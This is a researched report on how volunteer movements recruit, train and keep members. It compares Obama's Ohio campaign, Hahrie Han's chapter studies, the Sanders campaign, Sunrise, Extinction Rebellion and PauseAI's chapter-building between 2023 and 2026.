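A group that uses a ladder should measure conversion, the share of people on one rung who reach the next within a set time. In this example, only 20% of sign-ups ever meet an organizer. If the group raised that to 30% and nothing else changed, it would end up with seven or eight leaders instead of five. Raising any other rate by half would have the same effect, so it makes sense to start with the easiest one to improve. But the rates affect one another. If an organizer talks reluctant people into having coffee, a smaller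 share of the people who have coffee will go on to host a meeting.

A group should also measure retention, the share of people on each rung who are still active after, say, three months. If a group gains two leaders a month and loses a tenth of its leaders each month, it will level off at 20, because at that size it also loses two a month. Halving the loss rate would raise that limit to 40 without faster recruiting.

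For a month in the summer, headquarters asked Obama's Ohio staff for the number of one-to-one meetings, house meetings and new team leaders, but not the number of voters contacted. When a number looked high, Bird, by then running the general election campaign in Ohio, expected headquarters to ask whether the leaders were real. The regional director for southwest Ohio found it frightening to wait on voter contact. Her teams knocked on 2,500 doors on one Saturday in early September and 10,300 over a weekend in early October. People also become more willing to help as an election gets closer, so the training doesn't explain all of the rise.

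### What the most active chapters did

Han went on to study why some local groups get and keep more volunteers than others. For her 2014 book *How Organizations Develop Activists*, she spent two years studying two national associations, which she called by the pseudonyms People for the Environment and the National Association of Doctors. She chose six pairs of local chapters, three from each association. The chapters in a pair worked on similar issues in similar places and attracted similar people, but one had far more active members than the other. *What can EA community builders learn from citizen groups* quotes her findings at length. It is a post for organizers in effective altruism, a movement with close ties to AI safety.

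Han found three ways of working. "Lone wolves" tried to win with information, such as a legal brief or research report written by one expert. Mobilizers tried to win with numbers and took people as they were. Organizers also wanted numbers, but trained people to do more than they could when they arrived. She told the politics site Good Authority that the most active groups combined organizing with mobilizing.

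All three active environmental chapters mixed politics with socializing, such as dinners or bike rides, and none of the three less active ones did. Han watched activists spend up to half an hour on snacks and drinks one evening before they started phoning other members, and a man who had finished his list stayed to keep his friends company. Active chapters let volunteers plan events as well as attend them. In a less active chapter, a staff member spelled out each task to make it easy, which left volunteers nothing to decide. Two of the active chapters set up teams with a definite goal and an end date. Most chapters also had standing committees, on which a person could sit for years without much to do.

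Active chapters coached people too. Commons Library's *How Organizations Develop Activists* highlights how they had volunteers reflect on what had gone well or badly, as well as teaching them skills. One doctor, whom Han calls Dale, started as a caller at a phone bank. Other leaders then asked him to run one himself and helped him do it.

Han's comparison of chapters in pairs rules out some explanations, such as a more popular cause, but she studied only twelve chapters, and cause and effect may partly run the other way. She notes that the less active chapters held few social events partly because too few people would have come. She also recorded what leaders mentioned in interviews, which may leave out things they did. Most of the people she studied were white and fairly well off. A chapter can also have many busy volunteers without changing policy.

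Han's field experiments can separate cause from effect because she randomly assigned people to different messages. Han (2016) reports three in *The Organizational Roots of Political Activism*. In one, a health-reform group asked its 3,750 members to sign a pledge. Magee reports that 3.7% signed after a standard email, 8.9% after an email that mentioned their past contact with the group, and 11.0% after one that repeated their own words from an earlier survey. In another, new members were about three times as likely to recruit others if the request mentioned that they were new.

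In the third experiment, callers invited people who had been to one meeting to come to another, and asked some of them what they had thought of the first. According to Magee, 11.0% of those who were asked came, compared with 1.4% of those who got an ordinary call. Commons Library's *Hahrie Han on How Relationships Improve Mobilisation* gives 42% and 12.5% for the same experiment. The percentages may be based on different groups, such as everyone on the list and everyone who answered the phone, but both pairs show a large effect. The Commons Library reviewer was a little uneasy that an organization could use such phrases to fake a relationship. The experiments cover only the lower rungs of a volunteer ladder, so they don't show that a friendlier email produces team leaders.

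### Distributed organizing at 350.org and in the Sanders campaign

The Ohio campaign needed a paid organizer for every few teams. Distributed organizing, in which volunteers start groups on their own, needs far fewer.

The climate group 350.org used distributed organizing before it had much staff. The writer Bill McKibben and a few recent graduates of Middlebury College in Vermont founded the group in 2008. They named it after 350 parts per million, which they considered the safe upper limit for carbon dioxide in the air. They asked people everywhere to hold an event on October 24, 2009, show the number 350, and send in a photograph. Local volunteers chose the event and registered it on a shared online map. The group counted more than 5,000 events in over 180 countries. People could take part without joining anything or understanding much climate science, which helps explain the spread. But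 the photographs don't show whether participants ever met again. The Copenhagen climate summit that December ended without a binding treaty.

Bernie Sanders's 2016 campaign for the Democratic nomination gave its volunteers more to do. Most of its paid staff were in the states that voted first, so Becky Bond and Exley, advisers to the campaign, built a system for supporters everywhere else. Bond and Exley (2017) report in *Rules for Revolutionaries* that volunteers made 75 million phone calls, sent 8 million text messages and held more than 100,000 public meetings. Sanders lost, and the totals don't show how many votes the calls won.

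One of their rules, listed in Activist Handbook's *Rules for Revolutionaries*, is "The Work Is Distributed. The Plan Is Centralized". Headquarters decided which voters to call and what to say. Volunteers made the calls and also ran much of the operation, including the teams that trained callers and answered their questions. Another rule was to give away passwords, meaning that staff should let volunteers into the campaign's software instead of doing every small job for them. At mass meetings called barnstorms, an organizer explained the plan and asked people to stand up and offer to host a phone bank. Others signed up for one before they left.

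### Large requests or small ones first

At a barnstorm, organizers asked people on their first evening for something that Bray's staff in Ohio would have saved for a later step. Exley admired the Ohio method in 2008, when he described how Clay tested Fisher. By 2016, he and Bond believed that people had been "waiting to be asked to do something big to win something big", which Liacas quotes in a review of their book.

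Organizers who use a ladder assume that commitment grows as people do things, and that a large request will scare off someone who isn't ready. Bond and Exley assumed instead that many people were ready for a large request already. Someone willing to run an office who is asked only to sign a petition may reasonably conclude that the campaign doesn't need them.

Neither side has tested its view against the other's in an experiment. The Sanders totals are weaker evidence than they look, because anyone who came to a barnstorm had already become somewhat involved without an organizer's help, by following the race, answering an invitation and giving up an evening. The Ohio ladder was also less gradual than the word "ladder" suggests, since Clay asked Fisher to recruit others almost at once. Joy Cushman, who had trained Obama's staff, describes an approach between the two in the Scholars Strategy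 Network's *Series on How Organizations Develop Activists* (2015), in which the organizer gives people more responsibility than they can handle, then coaches them until they can handle it.

Whether to make a large request of volunteers depends largely on what happens if they fail and on the size of the group. If a phone bank host doesn't turn up, the campaign loses one evening's calls, while a bad team leader can lose it a whole neighborhood. If nine in ten people refuse a large request, a campaign with 100,000 names still gets 10,000 volunteers, while a group with 300 names gets 30 and has few other people left to ask.

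### Weaknesses and replies

These methods worked best in elections, which have a date, a target, money and constant news coverage. Ten days after Obama won in 2008, an activist in Pennsylvania told Ganz that volunteers were "twiddling our thumbs" and phoning their leaders to ask what came next. Liacas describes the Sanders method as distributed organizing helped by the rare energy of an American election. Campaign teams in Han's active chapters partly made up for the lack of an election date by setting their own end dates, though a group can easily move a deadline it has set itself.

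Funding also tends to end with the election. The political scientist David Karpf, writing in the Scholars Strategy Network series, recalls a Sierra Club program that paid for organizers at the 20 most promising sites. The chapters loved it, but the club closed it after a few years because a handful of large donors lost interest. Karpf hoped that Han's results would persuade funders that training volunteers was worth the cost.

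Critics also say that mass actions produce shallow commitment. Karpf answers that a campaign sometimes needs a lot of people to do one simple thing, and that organizers need a long list of supporters where they can look for leaders. Cushman puts more of the blame on organizers, who ask for little because they expect little. She admits that she and other white, college-educated organizers had often expected less of Black, Latino, immigrant and low-paid volunteers, and told themselves they were protecting those volunteers' time.

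But asking volunteers for more can wear them out. Noah Glusenkamp, who made mapping software for campaigns, points out in the same series that supporting volunteers can come close to therapy, and that organizers are often young and have no training in it. He wants campaigns to train them. Ganz's remedy for burnout is the team, which shares out the work a lone precinct captain would have to do. The core volunteers of 2012 were still giving more than ten hours a week, but they knew the work would end on election day. A group without an election can't promise its volunteers an end date.

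It's also unclear who a local leader answers to. Ganz often cites the feminist writer Jo Freeman, who argued in 1972 that a group without a formal structure will have a hidden one, which nobody can hold to account. His teams had written roles and shared their results. But in Ohio the staff picked the leaders, and the leaders reported to the staff. The volunteers under them had no vote on who led them or what the campaign stood for. That was reasonable enough when everyone had joined to elect one man, but people who join a permanent organization may want more say.

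In a distributed campaign, the staff know even less about what local groups do. Bond and Exley dealt with this by keeping the plan centralized, with one list of voters and one script. But the script helps volunteers only while they are reading from it, so when a guest at the phone bank later asks what the candidate would really do, the host has to answer from memory.

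## Momentum-driven mobilization in Sunrise and Extinction Rebellion, 2013–2022

Paul Engler and Carlos Saavedra wanted to teach newcomers a movement's plan so thoroughly that the newcomers could carry on without a headquarters. Volunteers ran much of Bernie Sanders's 2016 campaign, by comparison, but depended on headquarters for the plan. Engler had worked on union drives and campaigns against sweatshops. Saavedra, an undocumented immigrant from Peru, had helped lead United We Dream, which pressed President Obama to shield young immigrants from deportation. According to VICE's *These Activists Are Training Every Movement That Matters* (2019), they got to know each other in 2013 at the James Lawson Institute, a course on protest strategy that Lawson helped teach. In 2014, they and other organizers started a training program called Momentum, which had taught more than 1,500 activists by 2019.

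Paul Engler and his brother Mark, a writer, set out the method in *This Is an Uprising* (2016), which PauseAI later drew on. Paul had watched several protest movements grow quickly and then collapse. Occupy Wall Street began in 2011 as a camp against inequality in a New York park. It spread to hundreds of places within weeks, but few of its camps lasted more than two or three months.

### Structure and mass protest

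Mark and Paul Engler thought that American activists had split into two camps, one building lasting organizations and the other staging mass protests, and that a movement needs both. George Lakey recalled the quarrel in *Using momentum to build a stronger movement* (2016), his review of their book *This Is an Uprising* for Waging Nonviolence. In the late 1960s he taught at a small school for activists, and Saul Alinsky, the best-known community organizer in the country, visited every year. Lakey's students asked Alinsky how winning one neighborhood stop sign after another would ever change national institutions, and he asked them what organizations they had to show for their headlines.

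Alinsky practiced what the Englers call structure-based organizing, in which unions and neighborhood groups build a permanent membership and win concessions for it. To fill a rally, a senior organizer might call ten committee leaders, who each call ten members. Organizers know roughly who will come and can call them again next month, but they reach only people they already know. A mass protest can draw thousands of strangers, but most of them soon stop participating.

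Scholars had argued over the same question. In the 1970s Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward claimed that disruption had won the big gains of the 1930s and 1960s, and that building organizations had drained energy from it. The sociologist Aldon Morris replied that the sit-ins of 1960 had relied on Black churches, colleges and NAACP branches. Nashville fits his view better. *The Sunrise Movement's Hybrid Organizing* (Lasoff, 2020), an undergraduate thesis based partly on interviews with Sunrise's organizers, reviews this dispute.

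The Englers' favorite story is about Alinsky. In 1961, after mobs attacked the Freedom Riders in Alabama, his organizer Nicholas von Hoffman agreed to host some of the riders in a church gymnasium in Chicago. Von Hoffman expected a small turnout, because he had once gone to a rally about a lynching and found nobody else there, but the crowd filled the gymnasium and stretched down the block. As the brothers tell it in Waging Nonviolence, von Hoffman phoned Alinsky at three in the morning and said they should throw out their plans because this was "the moment of the whirlwind". Alinsky agreed, and they used the excitement to register Black voters across the city.

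### How the method works

Organizers begin by front-loading, which means setting a movement's story, strategy and rules before launch so that new groups can act without asking permission. Momentum's trainers called the result the movement's "DNA". If it was well designed, people in a town the founders had never visited could learn it at a training and start a group that behaved like the others.

The movement then needs a trigger event, a public shock that makes many people ready to act. It can come from outside, like a police killing or an industrial accident, but the Englers think activists can also create one. The Freedom Rides' planners scheduled stops in town after town because they expected segregationists to attack, and each attack put the rides back in the news.

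Such protests are meant to polarize. They make it hard for bystanders to stay neutral, and organizers bet that more of them will side with the protesters than against them. This can go wrong, since a blockade annoys people who are just trying to get home. The brothers' answer is that protesters should visibly sacrifice something, such as by spending a night in jail, because they think the public then resents the disruption less.

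The Englers measure momentum as the number of active supporters multiplied by how often they mobilize. By that measure, 500 people who protest twice a month have as much momentum as 1,000 who protest once a month. The formula leaves out how striking a protest is, which is odd, because Lakey concluded from the same book that drama often matters more than numbers.

If enough people respond to a trigger event, the result is what the brothers call a moment of the whirlwind, a surge of participation in which people whom no organization has recruited hold protests that no organization has planned. The surge soon passes because reporters move on, participants wear themselves out, and opponents recover from their surprise. Organizers therefore have a few weeks to absorb the newcomers into an organized group.

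One-to-one meetings are too slow to absorb a surge of newcomers. In *Need More People Power in Times of Crisis?*, Engler estimates that a lead organizer can realistically mentor one or two dozen people, but ten people might turn up at the office after one protest, 200 after the next, and then thousands. He proposes mass training, in which newcomers spend one or more days together learning the movement's whole DNA. They also tell one another why they came, as in Marshall Ganz's story of self. Engler thinks people change more readily when they are away from home among strangers.

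He took much of this from Otpor, the Serbian youth movement that helped bring down Slobodan Milošević in 2000. Otpor's recruits trained for a week and became members once they had planned and carried out a small protest of their own. The founders wrote down the curriculum and soon left the teaching to local chapters. By the time the movement had 20,000 members, it had more difficulty finding rooms than trainers.

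IfNotNow, a group of young American Jews who oppose US support for Israel's treatment of Palestinians, copied Otpor's training methods after Dani Moscovitch, who led its training program, was traveling up to 25 days a month. New trainers taught one part of a session at a time, after rehearsing it three times. But Moscovitch noticed that some people left with a five-year vision without knowing what to do in the next month.

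The brothers concede that most shocking events fade without much protest, so the theory is better at describing a whirlwind afterward than at predicting one. It's also hard to disprove, because when a movement fades, the theory's supporters can always say it absorbed people badly. The book's best cases are movements that had already taken off. Otpor had an advantage few other groups can copy, because every Serb knew who Milošević was and what it would mean for him to go.

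### Sunrise and the Pelosi sit-in

Twelve young climate activists founded the Sunrise Movement after training with Momentum. They began planning in early 2016 and launched in April 2017. Lawrence (2022), in *Understanding Sunrise, Part 1*, recalls that he and the other founders first planned for a Hillary Clinton presidency. When Donald Trump won, they aimed instead for a chance to pass federal climate law in 2021. They planned to recruit young people, pressure mainly Democrats, and campaign for a national program of public investment rather than continue fighting one pipeline or coal mine at a time. They expected most of their protests to get little notice but hoped that perhaps one in twenty would spread widely.

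Sunrise's organizers spent two years experimenting. They knocked on doors, spoke in schools and built time capsules about the climate, which took more effort than they were worth. "Birddogging", in which a young person confronted a politician in public while someone filmed it, worked much better and required few people and little training. In 2018 the 18-year-old Rose Strauss challenged Scott Wagner, a candidate for governor of Pennsylvania who had taken fossil fuel money, and the exchange got her into the New York Times.

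Strauss belonged to Sunrise Semester, a fellowship that put more than 70 young adults into eight shared houses in five swing states before the 2018 midterm elections. The fellows lived on small stipends, canvassed voters and recruited other volunteers. So before its trigger event, Sunrise had a trained core of members who knew one another well.

On November 13, a week after Democrats won the House of Representatives, Sunrise members held a sit-in at the office of Nancy Pelosi, the party's leader there. Estimates of their number range from 150 (Mother Jones) to 200 (Jaye and Lawrence 2022, *Understanding Sunrise, Part 2*) to about 250 (Lasoff). Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, newly elected to Congress, joined them. That day she, Sunrise and an allied group released a first version of the Green New Deal, a plan for the government to cut emissions while creating jobs and reducing racial inequality.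 The Mother Jones reporter thought the protest might have vanished from the news if Ocasio-Cortez had not stopped by. Her visit was partly a result of Sunrise's earlier work, since the group had supported her in her primary, but few groups can count on a famous ally at the right moment.

Sunrise was ready for the attention. Two days later, 400 people joined a conference call at which organizers explained the movement and what to do next. Within about a week of the sit-in, supporters held more than 100 protests in dozens of states, and in December 1,500 people came to Washington for more sit-ins. Lasoff reports that Sunrise grew from 25 hubs, its name for local chapters, to more than 100 in three weeks. It had hundreds by spring.

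Lawrence told Lasoff that "it was the structure that got us there", although a sit-in belongs to the mass protest tradition. The fellowship gave Sunrise enough trained people to hold the sit-in, and the publicity brought in far more people than the fellows could have recruited by knocking on doors. Sunrise came closest here to combining the two traditions as the Englers had hoped.

In February 2019 Ocasio-Cortez introduced a Green New Deal resolution with 67 co-sponsors. A survey in March found that 46% of likely voters supported the plan and 34% opposed it. Within a year of the sit-in, eleven of the twelve remaining Democratic presidential candidates backed the resolution, but Congress never adopted it. Sunrise was one of several forces pushing the party. Lawrence also credits two hot, smoky summers, destructive floods and the school strikes that Greta Thunberg had inspired in many countries.

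Nobody knows how many members Sunrise had. It claimed 15,000 in 200 hubs by the start of 2020, but a spokeswoman told E&E News that its size was hard to track because it had no formal national membership. The E&E News article, *More than warming. How a climate group became diverse*, reports about 10,000 "active members" in 2019 and more than 380 hubs launched over three years, but the launch count doesn't show how many hubs were still meeting.

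### What went wrong at Sunrise

In August 2019 Dyanna Jaye, Lawrence and other leaders met beside Lake Michigan and considered turning to local campaigns, which they thought might give the hubs deeper support and teach members more about strategy. After some agonizing, they stayed with the federal campaign and planned a year of growing protest, from disruptive strikes on Earth Day in April 2020 to a huge youth strike after the November election. By the end of March 2020, Sanders had almost no chance of the nomination and the pandemic had made gatherings impossible, so Sunrise was without a plan for the first time. Some hubs took up local versions of the Green New Deal or Covid relief, and others dissolved.

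Jaye and Lawrence attribute the movements' troubles to their organizing methods as well as to bad luck. Momentum had promised a hybrid of structure and mass protest, but its trainers never explained step by step how to build one, and most of the people they taught knew only the protest side. In practice the method was reduced to a slogan, "Act, Recruit, Train". Protests attracted newcomers, who learned how to hold more protests. Sunrise added techniques from election campaigns and distributed organizing, but little of what the labor organizer Jane McAlevey taught, such as identifying the workers whom others already follow and testing whether they can bring their colleagues along.

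New members loved the fast pace and the chance to lead something right away. Those who stayed longer got tired of pressing the same member of Congress again and meeting the same kind of people at each protest. Many hubs remained small groups of mostly white activists with college degrees. Jaye and Lawrence wish Sunrise had put down "more roots when the weather was good".

Lawrence and Jaye also think Sunrise misled its members about who was in charge. When volunteers asked how the movement made decisions, trainers said that hubs were autonomous and that any three people could act in Sunrise's name. That was true, but the trainers didn't mention the steering committee of about ten people, seven of them founders, who directed the national campaigns, fundraising and press messaging. In *Understanding Sunrise*, Lawrence and Jaye call this "a lie of omission". They had kept quiet about the committee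 because they knew that activists on the left distrust hierarchy.

As donations came in, Sunrise's paid staff grew from about a dozen in 2018 to more than 100 in 2020. Leaders, staff and volunteers came to want different things, and volunteers had the least say. A former volunteer wrote in The Princeton Progressive about serving on a Hub Council that was supposed to give local chapters, called hubs, a voice. When staff proposed a support program for the fifty strongest hubs, the council objected that a movement claiming five hundred hubs should not help only a tenth of them, but the staff went ahead anyway.

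Vagueness also caused problems. The founders deliberately left the details of the Green New Deal open so that unions, racial justice groups and socialists could each see their own hopes in it, which helped it spread. After March 2020, however, Sunrise had to decide what it would settle for. Lawrence says it couldn't, because the same vagueness had kept its members from falling out. An AI safety group could similarly recruit people with a slogan about stopping dangerous AI, then discover that half of them wanted a pause and the other half a permanent ban.

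Lawrence and Jaye now recommend a membership organization whose members choose its leaders and strategy. They offer this as a hypothesis, and Sunrise never tried it. The pandemic also makes their diagnosis hard to check, since it would have hurt any group that relied on in-person gatherings. They still suspect their plan for 2020 would have produced something good without the pandemic. But they date the trouble with making decisions to mid-2019, when Sunrise was still growing, so the pandemic can't be the whole explanation. Both had resigned from the leadership by the end of 2021. In August 2022 Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, with large subsidies for clean energy. Lawrence and Jaye consider the act Sunrise's biggest legislative victory, and they consider the decline of its own ranks its biggest loss.

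### Extinction Rebellion and planned arrests

In Britain, a small group called Rising Up! had spent two years on campaigns that mostly failed to attract attention. In December 2017 one of its members, Roger Hallam, wrote a strategy paper, which Carvalho and Gardner describe in *Extinction Rebellion*. Hallam accepted that most people might switch off if they heard the truth about climate change. But he thought 1 to 5% would be frightened enough to act, and that the group should ask them to break the law and go to prison if necessary. Levine and Kline's email experiments don't settle whether he was right, because they measured the average reader's response, while Hallam was looking for a small minority.

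Some of his colleagues wanted more preparation first, but the group launched Extinction Rebellion as its next campaign in 2018. Its speakers toured the country but at first attracted few people who weren't already activists. Then the journalist George Monbiot mentioned the campaign in the Guardian, and Sanders shared the article. At the end of October, about 1,000 people declared a rebellion outside Parliament and blocked a road. Police arrested fifteen of them.

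In April 2019, thousands of Extinction Rebellion protesters occupied bridges and junctions in central London for nearly two weeks, and police made more than a thousand arrests. Nearly three-quarters of the London participants had been to ten or fewer demonstrations. Soon afterward, Parliament declared a climate emergency. Extinction Rebellion takes credit for the declaration, which was not binding.

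Arrests were part of Extinction Rebellion's plan. They put pressure on the authorities, and protesters who accepted punishment showed how seriously they took the cause. But sitting on Waterloo Bridge had no direct link to climate change, whereas the Nashville students sat at the segregated lunch counters they were protesting, so Extinction Rebellion had to explain the connection with banners, speeches and statements in court.

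### Shared principles and local freedom

Extinction Rebellion set three demands and ten principles at the start, and anyone who follows the principles may act in its name. The principles, as currently worded in Extinction Rebellion's *Intro to XR*, include autonomy and decentralization, and one of them recommends "momentum-driven organising."

Extinction Rebellion's *XR Local Group Guide* (2022) describes how this worked in Britain after four years. Anyone could start a local group. Experienced members called gardeners helped new groups get started, and regional teams supported them. Each group had an integrator, who looked after newcomers for their first month or two, and newcomers might also have a "buddy" to answer questions. People who wanted to join protests had to take two courses, one on nonviolent direct action and one on their legal rights. Those who wanted to learn more could take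 a four-week part-time program. When the organizers asked members why they had stayed, the most common answers were that they felt appreciated, felt part of a community, and thought the group was effective. These answers resemble what Hahrie Han had found in the most active American chapters.

Scholars disagree about how much autonomy local groups had. Some describe a hierarchy in which efficiency occasionally came before democracy. Carvalho and Gardner acknowledge centralizing tendencies but stress that the movement had many centers, especially across borders. Its American branch added a fourth demand, on racial and indigenous justice, which other groups then adopted. The Scottish branch has its own set of demands. These changes are an open form of message drift, in which a movement's central claim changes as it passes from one recruit or chapter to the next. Members could read and debate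 the new versions, which they can't do when a speaker at a local meeting quietly changes the message.

The trouble with autonomy became obvious on October 17, 2019, when a few Extinction Rebellion members climbed onto commuter trains in east London during the morning rush hour. Angry passengers at Canning Town station pulled protesters down from a roof. Many members had opposed the action beforehand, but nobody had the authority to forbid it. The movement's principles required nonviolence but did not prevent protesters from targeting electric trains in a climate protest.

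### Nonviolence as a tactic

One criticism of the climate groups is that they kept nonviolence only as a tactic, whereas for Lawson it was a way of treating other people, including attackers. Extinction Rebellion's ninth principle commits members to nonviolence "as the most effective way to bring about change". Someone who is nonviolent only on those grounds has no reason to continue if they decide it doesn't work. The group's course on nonviolent action was also available online, where participants couldn't physically rehearse situations such as being dragged off a chair.

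The climate groups paid some attention to the older tradition. According to Sierra Club's *The Sunrise Movement Comes to Nashville*, Sunrise's founders studied the civil rights movement's songs as well as its protests, and Momentum had a session called "Why Did We Stop Singing?" Extinction Rebellion's principles tell members to avoid blaming individuals and to build a healthy culture within the group. These instructions are closer to Lawson's teaching than the ninth principle is. Carvalho and Gardner found the movement remarkably committed to nonviolence even when its members broke the law.

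The charge also idealizes the past, since many people in SNCC treated nonviolence as a tactic too. Protesters in London rarely faced anything like the mobs in Nashville, so they had less need for long rehearsals. Their good record also doesn't show how they would have behaved under that kind of attack.

### The 3.5% rule

Both movements took their target of mobilizing 3.5% of the population from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth. For a 2011 book, Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. They found that about half of the nonviolent campaigns and about a quarter of the violent ones had succeeded. Chenoweth later noticed that no government in the data had survived once 3.5% of its population had mobilized against it at the peak of a campaign, a finding that became known as the 3.5% rule.

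Sunrise's leaders calculated that 3.5% of Americans was about 11 million people, and hoped to bring that many into a day of mass noncooperation around the end of 2020. Extinction Rebellion wrote the 3.5% figure into its principles, and its local guide argues that a government could hardly ignore two million people on the streets of London.

Chenoweth and Stephan studied campaigns to bring down a government, drive out an occupier or break away from a state, mostly outside stable democracies. A large crowd can bring down a dictator by persuading soldiers and officials to stop obeying orders, but a campaign for a climate law needs legislators to write the law, pass it and keep it in force after the next election. The critics whom Carvalho and Gardner cite object to applying findings from dictatorships to democracies, and to treating social change as if it obeyed a law of nature. AI groups' goals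 differ even more from those of the campaigns studied, because an international treaty would need the agreement of many governments.

The researcher Alexei Anisin argues that the data leave out some failed nonviolent uprisings and count as nonviolent some movements whose members threw stones or burned cars. Few campaigns reach 3.5%, so the rule rests on a small number of cases. High participation may also be a result of success rather than its cause, since people are more willing to join a movement that already seems to be winning.

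In a 2020 paper, Chenoweth warned activists against using the 3.5% figure as a recipe. It describes past campaigns and doesn't predict the outcome of the next one. Most successful nonviolent movements never reached it, and one in Bahrain failed after more than 6% of the population had taken part. Organization, strategy and staying power probably matter as much as size, and movements often need them before they can grow that large. In a passage that Commons Library reprints, Chenoweth adds that a huge crowd is usually "the tip of the iceberg", with much wider public support beneath it. A group could get 3.5% of people onto the streets and still lack the wider support that produced such turnouts in past campaigns.

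Sunrise also counted support more broadly than Chenoweth, who had counted people who took part in a campaign's largest event. Varshini Prakash, Sunrise's executive director, included people who joined a protest, voted, donated or shared a post online. Even by its own generous count, Sunrise had 15,000 members, about one for every 730 supporters it hoped for.

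## How PauseAI built chapters and trained volunteers, 2023–2026

Joep Meindertsma started PauseAI in 2023 by opening a server on Discord, a chat platform, and recruiting people there. The group held a weekly call. Some members started groups in their own countries, usually alone, by handing out flyers or writing to politicians. Most had never organized anything before. Only a handful of people came to PauseAI's first protest that May, according to da Rui and Fournes in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. Alistair Stewart organized PauseAI UK's first protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office. The only other person there was Joseph Miller, who now directs PauseAI UK and described the protest to Foot (2026) in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*.

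Maxime Fournes, a former AI engineer, became PauseAI's chief executive after a change of leadership in December 2025. He and Matilda da Rui published their post in mid-2026 to ask for money, so they had reason to present the group's record favorably, but they acknowledge that its early years were shaky. Chapters often depended on one or two people, and some collapsed when those people got busy or moved away.

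### From sign-up to a local group

Will Petillo had been a teacher, a paralegal, a semiconductor engineer and a video game programmer before he joined PauseAI, about six months after it started. He had read about AI risk years earlier on LessWrong, a web forum that hosted much of the debate, but it felt urgent to him only once ChatGPT came out. In a May 2025 interview on the podcast Into AI Safety, *Getting Into PauseAI w/ Will Petillo*, he recalls seeing a link about a protest in California and joining the Discord server to argue, because he feared that protests would backfire. Anyone could join with one click, read the discussions and attend the weekly action meeting, where people described what they had done since the last one and asked for help.

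Petillo volunteered only a little at first. He worked on technical projects, including software for testing whether AI programs behave safely, and filmed interviews with researchers. He gradually decided that technical work depended on policy, because a good safety idea achieves little if all the money goes to a worse one. He was also tired of staring at code and enjoyed working with people. By May 2025 he was volunteering almost full time as head of onboarding, telling newcomers about the group's values, answering their doubts and finding them something to do.

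Petillo chose his own steps up the ladder of engagement, without anyone leading him. Someone else with the same doubts might have read the chat for a week and left. Newcomers get more help when their local organizer follows PauseAI's guide to local organizing. The organizer meets each newcomer one-to-one early on to learn why they joined, explain what the group is trying to do, and suggest a role. Someone who likes writing might become the media coordinator, who sends letters to newspapers, keeps in touch with local journalists and issues press releases before protests. Others might approach allied groups, plan events or arrange meetings with politicians. Both people should leave the meeting knowing the volunteer's next step.

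A PauseAI group meets for about an hour, weekly to monthly, and each member ends by naming a task to finish before the next meeting. A volunteer who wants to start another group begins by setting up a chat, finding a partner and listing the group on Discord. PauseAI also advises new organizers to write a campaign plan with numerical targets, such as the ten newspaper pieces, 50 phone calls and 50 letters to members of Congress in its sample plan. It recommends recruiting friends and colleagues first and inviting them to a specific event, such as a welcome meeting at the library at seven the next evening.

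Petillo did much of this organizing in Portland. He handed out flyers, gave a short talk at a library and let attendees discuss their views of AI. He signed up students at a college internship fair and planned to teach them the basics of activism, then send them to meet their state representatives. He told the podcast that PauseAI was by then putting more effort into local meetups and holding fewer protests, because five people with signs no longer made the news.

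PauseAI tells organizers to match people with work they will enjoy, whereas in Ohio, Ryan Clay tested future leaders with hard tasks. PauseAI's method probably keeps volunteers happier, but an organizer may not learn who can train others until a chapter needs a new leader.

PauseAI has also tried to fund volunteers so that they can give more time. In a Christmas appeal, it told donors that a stipend of €175 a month could allow someone with a few spare hours at weekends to lead a chapter. The target was €21,000, enough to support ten volunteers for a year, and the appeal had raised about half of it. PauseAI also offers small grants, typically of less than €2,000, for single projects such as an event or a survey.

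### Which methods PauseAI borrowed

Da Rui and Fournes name many of the people whose ideas they use. The guide's advice on meetings and pitches is uncredited, so resemblance is the only evidence that those methods were borrowed.

| PauseAI's practice | Older practice | Evidence of borrowing |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one meetings with new volunteers | Clay's meetings in Ohio | Resemblance only |
| A pitch that opens with the speaker's own story | Marshall Ganz's public narrative | Close resemblance |
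| Drinks, potlucks and game nights | Social events in Hahrie Han's active chapters | Resemblance only |
| Chapter leaders who train other leaders | Ella Baker's work with local leaders | PauseAI's leaders credit Baker and cite Han |
| Recruiting through friends | Doug McAdam's findings on Freedom Summer | PauseAI's leaders cite McAdam |
| Preparing for a surge of interest | The Englers' moment of the whirlwind | PauseAI's leaders cite the Englers |

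It is unclear whether PauseAI took the structure of its pitch from Ganz. PauseAI tells speakers to begin with their own story, move to the values they share with the audience, and finish with the urgency of the problem and something to do about it. Ganz teaches nearly the same order. But in PauseAI's sample pitch, the personal story is only that the speaker has just started a chapter and has come to talk about the risks of AI. Ganz would also want to hear what led the speaker to do this, which he thinks is most of what makes the structure work.

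The credits in the post also came late, after volunteers had been starting chapters for three years. Da Rui and Fournes describe most of these volunteers as learning by doing. The 2026 citation of Baker shows what PauseAI's leaders had read by then, and that reading may have shaped what they did next, but it doesn't show that anyone copied Baker when founding the French or German chapter. The new leaders also deliberately hired experienced movement builders, who may have brought methods with them.

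In a comment on the post, a director of PauseAI Australia described one lesson that clearly came from climate campaigning. A volunteer had suggested ethical investment guidelines that would account for how much each company adds to AI risk. When the director raised the idea at a meeting of national chapters, a representative who had worked on climate warned within minutes that companies could use such guidelines to look responsible without changing anything, and gave examples of greenwashing.

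### New groups in Germany and the PauseCon trainings

PauseAI Germany starts a local group by finding a possible leader, either among its volunteers or by contacting people in AI safety and effective altruism. A full-time volunteer who looks after local groups then plans a first event with people in the city, travels there, and helps them hand out flyers and advertise online. After the event, the new group joins a monthly call with the others, and the national chapter starts tracking its results. The chapter can supply topics and activities for meetings, but many groups prefer to try their own, and other groups repeat the ones that work.

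The national chapter also makes sure a group can survive if its leader leaves, because earlier PauseAI groups had failed at that point. Bernie Sanders's campaign could continue after a few phone banks failed, but PauseAI Germany has far fewer people to lose, so it makes sense to send someone to each new city. Spreading the routine quickly would take several traveling volunteers, since one person can start only a limited number of groups.

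PauseAI trains volunteers from different countries at conferences called PauseCon. At the first, in London in 2025, experts taught dozens of volunteers about advocacy, organizing and the technical side of AI governance. The volunteers also handed out flyers, made social media posts and held a protest. Around eighty people from fifteen countries came to the second, in Brussels in February 2026. Within weeks, some of them had founded PauseAI Belgium, launched what da Rui and Fournes call the year's largest AI safety events in Czechia, and started a group of volunteer lawyers to look into suing governments for neglecting AI risk. The German chapter gained another full-time organizer.

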